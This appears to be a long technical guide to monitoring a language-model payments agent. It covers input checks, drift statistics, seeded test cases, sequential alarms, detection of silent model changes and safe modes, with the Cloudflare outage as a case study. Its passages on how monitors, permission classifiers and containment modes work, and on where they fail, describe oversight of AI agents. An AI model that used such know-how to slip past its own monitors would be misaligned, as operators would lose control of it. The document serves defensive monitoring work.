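### Fields that disagree and layouts nobody has seen

The fifth check looks for contradictions, such as postcode 6000 with the town of Ljubljana. The program can't repair this because either field could be wrong. A Slovenian address with a Lithuanian account number is unusual but not contradictory, since plenty of firms bank abroad. Holding all such payments would create false holds for little benefit, so the program might pass the mismatch to the agent as information.

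Verification of payee adds a comparison with the account holder's name, and the payee's bank answers "match", "close match", "no match" or that it couldn't check. As EBA notes, banks have no common method for comparing names, so "ABC Ltd" against "ABC Limited" can pass at one bank but not at another. Firms that trade under several names or collect money on behalf of affiliates can also get a "no match" when nothing is wrong.

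The last check scores how unlike past inputs a record is. One simple version looks only at the layout, meaning which fields are full and which are empty. If c of the last N records had the same layout, the score is:

score = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + 1))

The payments company receives about 120,000 requests in 30 days. A layout that half of them share scores about 1, and one that has never occurred scores about 16.9. If the company quarantines any record that scores 10 or more, it holds back layouts that appear in about one in 1,000 requests or fewer.

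This works badly if the program adds each new record to its count. After 117 structured addresses, the layout is common enough to score below 10. At 2,000 a day, that takes less than an hour and a half, and the alarm then stops even though nobody has fixed the problem. The company should freeze the reference set and add a new layout only after someone has tested the agent on it.

Layout scores don't detect new spellings or wording. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, can detect some of these changes by measuring a record's distance from the most similar past records. With either method, a high score means only that the record is unfamiliar. For example, the first customer from a new country will look unusual but may be legitimate. Determining whether a stream of unfamiliar records amounts to drift is a statistical task for monitoring.

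### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has published an unusually full account of an outage caused by unchecked input to a classifier. The classifier was a conventional machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a bot, not a language-model agent. The outage hit X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

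The bot classifier bases its estimate on a set of features, which are measurable traits of a request. Every few minutes, a database query writes the list of features to a file, which Cloudflare distributes to all its servers. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query could now read a second set of tables, and because it didn't specify which set to use, it returned duplicate rows.

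The proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, allowed for at most 200 features. The classifier used about 60, so the limit must have seemed generous. The new file exceeded it. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the query must have brought in other rows as well.)

Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy. The newer one crashed, and visitors to the websites behind it got error pages. The older one kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, without any error, so customers with rules to block bots blocked real users.

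Cloudflare's account gives the time of the first failures as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. An attack seemed even more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, also went down by coincidence.

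After tracing the errors to the file, the team stopped distributing new versions and restored an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06. The bot scores took longer to recover than the traffic. At 16:04, Cloudflare (2025) was still warning on its status page that the scores would sometimes be wrong or missing.

The limit of 200 was in effect a length check, but Cloudflare had no sensible response to a file that failed it, such as refusing the file and keeping the previous one. A test for duplicate feature names would also have caught the problem before the file left the database. Cloudflare promised to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users.

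An allowed value can also mean that data is missing. According to Cloudflare's documentation, bot scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a human), and zero means that Cloudflare did not compute a score. Cloudflare warns that a zero doesn't mark a request as safe or human. But a customer who writes a rule to block every score below 30 also blocks zero, because the rule treats a missing score as strong evidence of a bot.

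Cloudflare's customers got false positives, which people notice quickly, but the same mistake in a payments agent would let through payments that should be held. Suppose the agent holds payments with a similarity score of 85 or more, and the name-matching program returns zero when it fails. The agent would treat zero as a sign that the payee resembles nobody on the list, and pay. It would be safer to leave the score empty when the program fails and to hold any payment that has no score.

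### What Cloudflare changed, and what still went wrong

On 3 December 2025, about two weeks after the outage, Cloudflare had another problem with bot scores. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025), a copy of the company's notices on a site that tracks outages, records that an incorrect score of 1 was increasing blocked traffic. Cloudflare posted a fix six minutes after its first notice. The notices give no cause. Because 1 is a valid score, unlike zero, a check for allowed values would have passed it, and the only sign of a problem would have been an unusual number of ones.

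A larger outage, unrelated to the classifier, occurred two days later. While responding to a security flaw, engineers switched off an internal testing tool, and the change spread across the network within seconds. Code in the older proxy then referenced an object that was no longer there. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. In its account of the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) said that the changes promised in November would have helped but were not finished.

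Cloudflare's follow-up plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identified two points where the November failure could have stopped. The proxy could have used tested default values when it couldn't read the file, and it could have let traffic through with a rough classification when the bot classifier failed.

The work was complete by May 2026. According to Cloudflare (2026), most configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic monitoring and reversal. If the system can't read a new file, it rejects it and keeps the old one. If there is no old one, it fails open, letting traffic through unchecked. Engineers must also make their programs confirm that the systems they depend on are in the expected state before processing anything. By Cloudflare's own estimate, the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Gradual release with monitoring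 makes that believable for a file that crashes something.

Failing open suits a company whose customers would rather admit a few bots than lose their websites for three hours. But if a payments company's sanctions screen failed open, the company would pay people it had not checked.

The new safeguards help less when the output is valid but wrong. On 5 May 2026, four days after announcing that the work was complete, Cloudflare began investigating two bot-detection rules that were wrongly flagging traffic. In its status log, *Bot Management Issues* (2026), the company first dated the problem to 1 April and later to some time before that. It switched the feature off and began restoring it in stages on 18 May. Again the company gave no cause, so this may not have been an input change. Still, the rules misclassified some customers' traffic for more than a month before Cloudflare acted, whereas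 the November crash lasted a few hours. In June, legitimate requests were again getting low bot scores, according to a later notice on the same tracking site, IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2026).

### Valid records that the agent still misreads

A record can pass all six checks and still lead the agent to the wrong answer. For example, a new request form for the payment to Modri Žerjav Shipping might ask for the payee's "correspondence address". The clerk might then enter the address of the firm's accountant in Ljubljana and write the name without the accent, as "Modri Zerjav Shipping".

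Every field in the payment is present and short enough. The letters are all Latin, the country code is SI, the postcode belongs to Ljubljana, and the layout is usual. But the name is only similar to the listed one unless an earlier step removes accents from both, so the agent will hold the payment only if the address also matches. The address now belongs to someone else, so the agent approves the payment.

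The program cannot detect from the record that the meaning of the address field has changed. The reworded form that began every request with "As confirmed" would pass for the same reason. A company can find such changes only by tracking them at the source, for example by requiring anyone who edits a form to tell the people who run the agent, or by testing the agent's answers.

Adding stricter rules after each such failure would catch some more errors, but those rules often reject ordinary, correct names.

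### People whose names break the rules

Programmers tend to write rules for names like their own. A rule might require a first name and a surname, with at least two letters in each and no punctuation. It would reject the many Indonesians who have only one name, people with the Korean surname O, and anyone who types the apostrophe in O'Brien. Some programs also mistake the surname Null for an empty field.

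Suppose 1% of the payments company's 3,980 legitimate requests a day go to people whose names break such a rule. If the program sends them all to staff, it adds nearly 40 false holds a day to the existing 80, and the false-hold rate rises from 2% to about 3%. This average understates the effect on those people, because their requests are held every time, while the existing holds fall at least partly on different people from day to day. Someone who receives a monthly salary through the company would have every payment delayed.

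Rejecting records that lack a surname is worse, because people find ways around the rule. A clerk who has to fill in a surname for a man called Suparman may enter "Suparman Suparman". That name is no longer identical to a "Suparman" on the sanctions list, so the agent will hold the payment only if the address matches as well, which makes a miss more likely.

The banks' name checks have the same difficulty. Numeral's *Matching algorithm*, a page from a payments software company, warns that an algorithm that returns "no match" too readily can prevent people from receiving money meant for them. One that returns "close match" too readily exposes the bank's account data, because the payer then sees the account holder's real name. Numeral lets its customers set the threshold between the two results.

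Before the checks became compulsory, EBA predicted that people who kept seeing mismatches over trivial spelling differences might learn to disregard all warnings, including real ones. Staff who clear 40 harmless names a day could easily develop the same habit.

A company can test a new rule before enforcing it by running it on last month's payments and checking which ones it would have held. If most of those payments have correct names, the rule should add a note to the record and let the agent continue. For customers whose names staff have already verified, the company can store an exception to the formatting rule, tied to both the name and the account number so that it lapses when either changes. The company must still compare every payment against the sanctions list, because a customer's name may have been added since staff verified it.

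## Monitoring for drift when the right answers are not known

Checks on single records can't detect when the agent misreads a well-formed record. To find those errors, the company has to compare many of the agent's decisions with the right answers, called labels, which it usually doesn't have. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives fraud as an example. A company may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback. Loan defaults take months to appear.

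The payments company's labels also come mostly from held payments. Staff review every held payment, so the company soon knows how many holds were false. Nobody reviews the approved payments, so the company may learn of a miss only if a regulator or another bank finds it. Apple took two years to find SIS d.o.o. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in safety classifiers, which block harmful requests to AI systems. Harmful requests that a classifier misses count as passed traffic and don't change the number of blocks.

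Auditing a random sample of approvals is impractical because misses are so rare. After the new address format arrives, the agent approves about 3,908 requests a day, eight of them wrongly. An auditor who checks 100 approvals a day will find one miss every five days on average. To be 95% confident that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is a miss, auditors would have to check about 3,000 random approvals and find no misses. At three minutes each, these checks would take 150 hours.

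A targeted audit finds more misses. Suppose 200 of the payees approved each day have names similar to one on the sanctions list. All eight daily misses are among them, so an auditor who checks 50 of the 200 finds about two misses a day, compared with one every four days before the change. The auditor has to read the original message because the address is missing from the prompt. This audit wouldn't help if the input change made listed names look less similar, as a new writing system can, because those payees would no longer be among the 200.

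Most monitoring relies on indirect signals rather than known right answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry writing, found much work on changes in inputs and outputs, but only two sources that monitored concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. The review concludes that current methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

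### Statistics on the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) compares how traffic divides into categories now with how it divided in a reference period. For each category, the company calculates the following and adds up the results:

(share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

Before the change, all the payments agent's requests used the old address format. The formula doesn't work with a share of zero, so the company enters 0.1% for the new format and 99.9% for the old one. Each format now makes up 50% of requests.

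Old format: (0.5 − 0.999) × ln(0.5 / 0.999) = 0.345

New format: (0.5 − 0.001) × ln(0.5 / 0.001) = 3.101

The index is about 3.4 when 0.1% replaces zero, and the customary alarm level, which comes from credit scoring, is 0.25. The index's exact value means little because it depends on the replacement. It would be 2.3 with 1% and 4.6 with 0.01%. With 0.1%, the index passes 0.25 once the new format makes up about 6% of traffic.

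The index would also be 3.4 if the copying program handled the new format perfectly and the agent made no extra errors, because it shows only that the inputs changed. It also covers only the categories that somebody chose, and it would have stayed near zero if the company had calculated it for the payee's country.

For numbers such as the length of an address, a two-sample test is more natural. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the share of records at or below each possible value, in the old data and in the new, and finds the largest gap between the two:

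D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

Half the records now have an empty address in the finished prompt, so if the company measures the length of the address there, D is about 0.5. This measurement is more useful than the PSI on the format because an empty address is a fault in itself, whereas a new format is not.

Large samples make such tests too sensitive. If the company compares one day's 4,000 requests with the previous month's 120,000, a gap of about 0.022 is significant at the usual 5% level, and ordinary changes in business could produce a gap that size every week. In one of its tests, DataEval counts no more than 75 records towards the sample size so that trivial differences don't set off an alarm.

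Tests of one field at a time miss changes in how fields relate to each other. If clerks start entering the town of the payee's head office, each town may appear about as often as before, but next to different streets. A domain classifier, a small model trained to tell old records from new ones, can catch this. The company measures the model's success by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random new record above a random old one. A value of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance, and 1.0 means it separates the two groups perfectly. In the payments example, the AUROC would be about 0.75, because half the new records have the unfamiliar format and the rest look like the old ones. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average embeddings of the two groups and suits free text.

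Rabanser and colleagues showed in 2019 that shift detectors can fail silently or raise needless alarms (cited in Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026, *Drift-to-Action Controllers*). More recently, Leest and colleagues simulated several data faults in a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In week 6 a failed lookup removed the profiles of a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would barely have improved the predictions. A less conspicuous error in the table of payment methods did the most damage, so an engineer who began with the largest shift would have repaired the wrong fault first.

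### Output rates on a control chart

The company can monitor the agent's answers instead of its inputs. A control chart plots a daily count against fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal average. The agent normally holds about 99 requests a day. If the mix of requests were the same every day, chance would give this count a standard deviation of about nine. The number of requests also varies, which raises the standard deviation to about ten, so the limits are about 69 and 129.

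After the change, the average daily count falls to 92, well inside the limits. The daily chance of crossing one is still below 1%, so the chart would probably trigger no alarm for months.

A company that is prepared to wait can accumulate small shortfalls. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this with a running total:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + (99 − holds today) − 3.5)

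The 3.5 is half the fall the company wants to detect, and it keeps the total near zero in normal times. With the alarm set at 54, the chart gives about one false alarm a year and takes about 15 days on average to detect the fall to 92. By then the agent has approved about 120 payments it should have held.

Even that assumes nothing else affects the holds. If false holds rose by seven a day, the total would stay at 99 and a chart of it would not show the problem. A fall is also easy to explain away, because Swift and others have promised that structured addresses will reduce false alerts.

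Splitting the count helps more than waiting. The company can count the holds that depend on a matching address separately from those for an identical name. In the half of the traffic that changed, address matches used to produce about seven holds a day and now produce none. If the agent were working normally, a day with none would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 days, so the company can detect the problem on the first day. But this is possible only if someone was already recording the reason for each hold and the format of each request. The split also works this well only because the fault stopped address matches from producing any holds at all.

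OpenAI (2026) records similar data on Codex, its coding agent. The logs include every decision to allow or refuse tool use, and OpenAI uses them to see how often the network restrictions block a request or require approval. These rates show where the rules are a nuisance, but a fall in blocks could mean either that developers are making safer requests or that the agent is letting more through.

### Seeded cases that follow the traffic

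A seeded case is a test request, with a known right answer, that the company adds to live traffic. For instance, the company might submit a test payment to a firm on the sanctions list, with the name slightly misspelled, and see whether the agent holds it. Seeded cases let the company measure the miss rate without waiting for labels.

Suppose the company sends 50 such cases a day, all of which the agent should hold.

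| Format of the 50 cases | Expected misses before the change | Expected misses after |
|---|---|---|
| All old | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All new | (not yet in use) | 37.5 |
| 25 old, 25 new | (not yet in use) | 20 |

Seeded cases have to be updated to match the real traffic as it changes. A company still using last year's cases would see two or three misses a day and conclude that nothing was wrong, while the agent missed 40% of the real cases. If all 50 seeded cases were in the new format, the company would see about 37 misses. If they were split evenly between the old and new formats, as the real traffic is, it would see 20 misses, or 40%, which matches the real miss rate.

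The test set doesn't have to match the proportions of formats in traffic exactly. If only 2% of requests had the new format, a proportional set of 50 would contain one of them, which is too few to show anything. But five are enough for an early warning. If the alarm goes off when the agent misses at least three of the five, an agent that misses 5% would set it off about once in 900 rounds, and one that misses 75% would set it off in nine rounds out of ten. The company can include at least five cases of every common format, then weight the results by each format's share of traffic to estimate the overall miss rate.

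The cases also have to enter at the start of the process. In the payments example, the program that copies the address into the prompt is at fault. If engineers write test prompts by hand and send them straight to the model, every prompt contains an address and the agent passes. A realistic case starts as a payment message. An easy way to make one is to take a live message from this week, keep its layout, and replace the payee with a listed firm. The payment system must recognise these messages and never send the money, and the agent must not be able to recognise them. (Companies can test human reviewers with seeded cases too.)

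Seeded cases test the agent only on the bad requests that somebody thought of, and statistics can't fix that. If the company makes all its variants by swapping two letters, it learns nothing about how the agent handles Arabic names in Turkish spelling. The 40% in the table matches the real miss rate only because the seeded cases are as hard as the real ones.

The old, fixed set is still useful. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known answers and rerunning it whenever the provider, the model version or the settings change. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such a set to monitor a language model that grades another system's output. Because the items never change, changes in the system under test can't affect their grades, so any shift in those grades must come from the grader. The payments company can use the same reasoning. If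 the agent fails the new-format cases but still handles the old ones as well as before, the cause is probably the inputs. If it starts failing the old ones, somebody has changed the model, the prompt or another part of the system.

### Silent changes in a hosted model

That somebody may be the company that runs the model. Many agents use a model on a provider's computers, and the provider can change it without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) over more than four months. For each, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next tokens, the pieces of words from which it builds its answers. These probabilities wobble even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 hours and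 compared each day with the next:

S = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Because the 37 changes are unconfirmed, some may be false alarms.

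Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities. A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the answers. The method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are nearly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other at the lowest randomness setting. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. The researchers tracked 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

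These tests are extremely sensitive. The 2025 method could detect a single step of additional training on one example, a change unlikely to affect a sanctions decision. As with the PSI, an alarm is a reason to run the seeded cases again. If the payments agent begins to fail and the tests detect no change in the model, engineers can look at the inputs first.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

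Researchers have tried to skip the labels altogether and estimate a model's accuracy from its behaviour on live inputs. The simplest approach uses the model's confidence. If a model gives probability p to each possible answer, its uncertainty is the entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

When a model chooses between two answers, the entropy is about 0.06 if it gives one of them a probability of 99%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. If average entropy rises, the model is probably receiving inputs that are harder for it to classify. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses entropy to estimate a language model's accuracy on each slice of traffic, so that engineers know which slice to investigate. It recommends that users first validate the method on their own model and task.

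DataEval's documentation warns that confidence signals miss inputs that the model misclassifies confidently. This can happen with the payments agent, because its model correctly applies the rule to a prompt with no address, so its confidence need not drop. Its average entropy might even fall, because an empty field gives the model less to consider.

Another approach reuses old labelled data. Suppose that a tenth of last year's payments went to Turkey and a fifth do now. The company can count last year's Turkish payments double and recalculate the agent's accuracy. This method, called importance weighting, assumes that a record means the same thing now as it did then. A fault in the data breaks that assumption, as Leest and colleagues showed with the music service. In one test, customers really did listen less. In another, a failed lookup set the listening figures of half the customers to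 zero. A rival method, optimal transport, assumes that the records have changed but the customers haven't. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| What happened | Assuming no change in accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A lookup failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

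Each method worked only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, it would have been better to assume that accuracy hadn't changed. The payments agent's missing addresses resemble the failed lookup, so importance weighting is the wrong method. It would work poorly anyway, because there are no old records in the new format to give extra weight to.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in the labelled data. The payments company could take old requests with known answers, delete the address from half of them and run the agent again. If the set included enough bad requests, the company would measure a miss rate of about 40%. In the researchers' experiments, combining this with a correction for changes in the customers generally gave the best estimates. On 12 public datasets with missing values, the combination cut the average error in F1 from 4.8 points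 to 2.6. But the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so they knew what they were. In the twelve-week example, the estimate still did not show a sharp fall in week 8 that came from the original data. The method is therefore better suited to measuring the damage from a known fault than to discovering one.

Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier so that they can draw many slightly different versions of its last layer. On familiar data, they record how often the main version differs from the version that disagrees with it most. They raise an alarm when the disagreement on new data exceeds nearly all of those earlier values. With 50 unlabelled records, the method detected 69% of harmful shifts in heart-disease data from different hospitals,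 74% in a set of photographs and 99% in images of tissue. With ten records, it detected 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely from run to run. On real hospital records from 2018 onwards, where accuracy barely fell, the method raised few alarms.

That method requires access to the classifier's internals, which users of a hosted model don't have. They could run a second model, but if it gets the same prompt, with the same empty address, it also approves. The second check has to be independent of that prompt. A fuzzy-matching program that reads the original message would find the address and disagree with the agent about the seven extra misses a day. It would also disagree about many innocent payees, so the company would track the daily number of disagreements rather than investigate each one. Fuzzy methods run so fast that this would cost almost nothing.

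### Tests that allow constant checking

With any of these signals, the company will want to check the results every day, or every hour, and stop the agent if they are bad. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, but a 79% chance of at least one if it is run on fresh data every day for a month. *Who Drifted* tried a rival monitoring procedure on data in which nothing changed, and the procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

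Sequential tests solve this, and the easiest way to understand them is as a bet. The company starts with one imaginary euro and bets that the agent has become worse than its normal 5% miss rate. After each seeded case, it multiplies its money as follows:

after a miss: × 0.40 / 0.05 = × 8

after a correct hold: × 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ × 0.63

The bet multiplies the money by 8 after a miss and by 0.63 otherwise. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 40% miss rate divided by its probability at the normal 5%. If the agent still misses 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier, 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.63, is 1 apart from rounding. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a starting stake of 1 euro ever reaches c euros is then at most 1/c, however often the company checks. An alarm set at 1,000 euros therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever going off while the miss rate stays at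 5%. Starting from 1 euro, four misses in a row are enough to trigger it, since 8⁴ is 4,096.

The drawback is that the company loses money while nothing is wrong. After 50 normal cases, it typically has less than a ten-millionth of a euro left, and it would have to win back the loss before the alarm could sound. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses an established remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. A new bettor starts with one euro at every case, and the alarm sounds when all the bettors together have c euros. False alarms will now happen eventually, but on average at least c cases apart. With c at 20,000 and 50 seeded cases a day, that is at least 400 days. If half the cases have the new format, the alarm sounds after about 20 cases, which is less than half a day.

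*WATCH* itself uses a more general bet, a conformal test martingale, which doesn't require anyone to guess the new miss rate. It gives each new record a strangeness score and ranks the score among those of n reference records:

p = (number of higher scores + a random share of the ties) / (n + 1)

As long as nothing changes, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes money on average. If unusual records become common, p is often small, and a bettor who backs small values makes a lot of money. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software library that includes such tests, with an alarm when the bettor's money reaches 1,000 times the starting stake.

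Prinster and colleagues compared their method with a test that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2021, which tracks a model's error rate. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, the new method needed an average of 116 records to detect a harmful change in data on medical spending, compared with 537 for the older test. It was also more than three times as fast on two other datasets. It can ignore harmless shifts by giving more weight to reference records that resemble the new ones. However, its main test needs the right answer for every record immediately, and the payments company has those only for its seeded cases. On live traffic, the company could run the secondary test, which uses only the inputs and, like the PSI, can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

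Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, look for a middle way, with a few true labels and many guesses. A second model labels all the records, and people label a small random sample. The estimate is then:

error rate according to the second model + (true error rate − second model's version) on the sample

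The part in brackets corrects the second model's mistakes, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor. A better model makes the estimate more precise. In one experiment, the researchers gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 on, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method, using one true label and 15 guesses per step, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using true labels alone. In a test with images, a method that used no labels never raised an alarm.

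The gain of 30 steps is modest. The alarm still came about 220 steps after the violation, even though the researchers accepted a false-alarm probability of up to 25%. Part of the delay comes from averaging errors since the start of monitoring, because a recent decline changes the average slowly after a long good record. The payments company should monitor the miss rate on seeded cases instead of its overall error rate, which rises only from 2.0% to 2.2% and would stay within any sensible tolerance.

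Lamaakal and colleagues' system keeps running normally only while an upper bound on the error rate, calculated from a small random sample of recent labels, stays below a limit. Two misses in 50 seeded cases, for example, give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the miss rate if the company checks once, and a somewhat higher one if it checks continually. If the company stops sending these cases, it can no longer show that the rate is low enough and has to restrict the agent. That seems the right default for sanctions, where the right answers are usually unknown, although it would cause needless interruptions in a low-risk job such as sorting support tickets.

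### Setting limits that staff will respect

It is easy to build too many monitors. If the company tracks 40 statistics and tests each one daily at the 5% level, it gets two false alarms a day even when nothing is wrong. Within weeks, staff will close alarms unread, including any that signal real drift. Setting the limits at three standard deviations would reduce false alarms to about one every nine days.

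A better starting point is the number of false alarms that staff can investigate properly. If they can handle one a month, and the company runs 40 tests a day, then it runs 40 × 30 = 1,200 tests a month and each can have a false-alarm probability of one in 1,200. For a statistic that follows a bell curve, that puts the limits at about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean. Real traffic changes on weekends, holidays and paydays, so the company should also run the monitors on last year's data and count the alarms.

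Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter limit in their 2025 study. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They ran about 375,000 hourly tests. Even with normally distributed data, a limit of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms, compared with the 37 changes they reported. They presumably missed some smaller changes because of the strict limit.

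The amount of data behind each test matters as much as the limit. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches of images generally made shifts easier to detect but took longer to collect. Nguyen and colleagues point out that small batches give noisier results and more alarms, so the right size depends partly on how much alert fatigue users can tolerate, though they didn't measure that fatigue.

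The company can avoid much of this trade-off by testing the agent automatically before alerting anyone. When there is a new address format, a burst of strange records or a suspected change in the hosted model, the system can run five seeded cases of the affected kind and message staff only if the agent misses at least three. Most changes are harmless, and checking them this way costs a few cents and takes no staff time. The company still needs to run a daily round of seeded cases to catch changes that don't show up in the input statistics.

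If the company calculated the PSI on the payments agent's most recent 4,000 requests, the value would pass 0.25 about three hours after the new format arrived. By then the agent would have wrongly approved about one payment, compared with 80 over the ten days in which nobody noticed.

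## Safe modes: limiting what the agent may do

Monitoring can raise an alarm within hours of a new address format arriving, but the payments company may take days to discover that a copying program is losing addresses. To limit the harm in the meantime, the company needs a safe mode, prepared in advance, in which the agent is allowed to do less, or nothing, on its own.

Switching the agent off would prevent eight bad payments a day but hold up 3,980 legitimate ones. Drift often affects only part of the traffic, so a narrower restriction is usually less disruptive, provided the company can tell which part is affected.

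### Five steps down from full autonomy

The payments company could prepare five modes.

| Mode | Trigger | Who may order it | Cost | Test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the affected kind of input | The agent misses three of five seeded cases of that kind | A circuit breaker or the engineer on duty | About 1,990 legitimate payments a day wait, if the new format is affected | Send seeded cases of several kinds and check that only the affected kind waits |
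| Suggest but not act | Misses across several kinds of input | The head of payments, who has to find the staff | About 195 hours of staff time a day, at three minutes per suggested approval | Have staff handle a day's volume with some wrong suggestions mixed in |
| Fixed rules or fuzzy matching | The model is unavailable, or fails seeded cases it used to pass | The engineer on duty, using rules that compliance staff have approved | More false holds | Run the rules on recent payments in every format |
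| Last known good version | Errors begin just after the company changes the agent | The engineer on duty | The company loses later improvements | Run this week's seeded cases through the old version |
| Full stop | Misses that nobody can trace to one kind of input | The incident commander | All 3,980 legitimate payments wait | Stop the agent in a drill and check that no payment leaves |

The Coalition for Secure AI lists similar measures, including disabling an agent's tools and putting a person in the loop. It advises organisations to standardise their fallback modes and hold drills that measure how long containment takes. It also recommends copying the evidence before containing anything. For the payments agent, that means saving the finished prompts, because the missing addresses are visible only there.

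In "suggest" mode, staff need to see the original payment message as well as the prompt. Even then, they may simply accept the suggestion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

When an outside change alters an agent's inputs, the last known good version works only on the old inputs. Returning to it would not help the payments company. Nobody changed the company's agent, and last month's version loses structured addresses too. Cloudflare could end its outage by restoring an earlier file because its own database query had produced the bad one.

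A rollback can also do harm if it restores too much. Suppose the company saves the prompt, the model settings and the sanctions list together, and returns to a copy that is three weeks old. The agent would then approve payments to firms that the authorities had added to the list in those three weeks. The company should store the list separately and always use the current one.

### Enforcing a mode from outside the agent

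A safe mode can use permissions in the payment system to stop the agent from releasing payments in the new format. This is safer than adding an instruction to the prompt, because a prompt instruction depends on the judgement of the agent that is failing.

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes. In Manual mode it can read files but has to ask the user before most other actions. In auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes that users can't change the mode by asking Claude in the chat. If a user says "don't push" in the chat, the classifier will block matching actions, but that protection can be lost if the software drops the message when condensing a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written deny rule.

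According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, has two separate controls. A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. A company can therefore make Codex read-only without relying on the model to follow instructions.

Responders also need to account for work already in progress. Administrators can switch off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organisation. From version 2.1.251, a running session leaves auto mode when it receives that setting; in earlier versions, it stayed in auto mode until it ended. When a user changes the mode while the classifier is still checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have sent that action to the classifier. Changing the mode also clears stored verdicts on network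 connections.

The payments company faces the same problem with payments the agent has approved but the bank has not yet sent. A stop order that affects only new requests would still let those payments go out. In a drill, staff should therefore check outgoing payments as well as the agent's status page.

### What each choice costs

Suppose a miss costs the company 5,000 euros on average, in penalties and legal work, and a false hold costs 10 euros, in staff time and delay. Then:

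daily loss = misses × 5,000 + false holds × 10

| Choice | Misses | False holds | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8 | 80 | 40,800 |
| Stop the agent | 0 | 3,980 | 39,800 |
| Hold only new-format requests | 0.5 | 2,030 | 22,800 |

On a normal day before the change, the loss was 5,800. Holding requests in the new format leaves an average of half a miss a day in the old format. It also delays 1,990 legitimate payments in the new format, in addition to about 40 false holds in the old one. These figures assume that staff make no mistakes when reviewing requests.

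The ranking depends on how much worse a miss is than a false hold. With a false hold still at 10 euros, the daily losses are:

| Cost of a miss | Carry on | Hold new format | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **8,800** | 20,800 | 39,800 |
| 5,000 | 40,800 | **22,800** | 39,800 |
| 50,000 | 400,800 | 45,300 | **39,800** |

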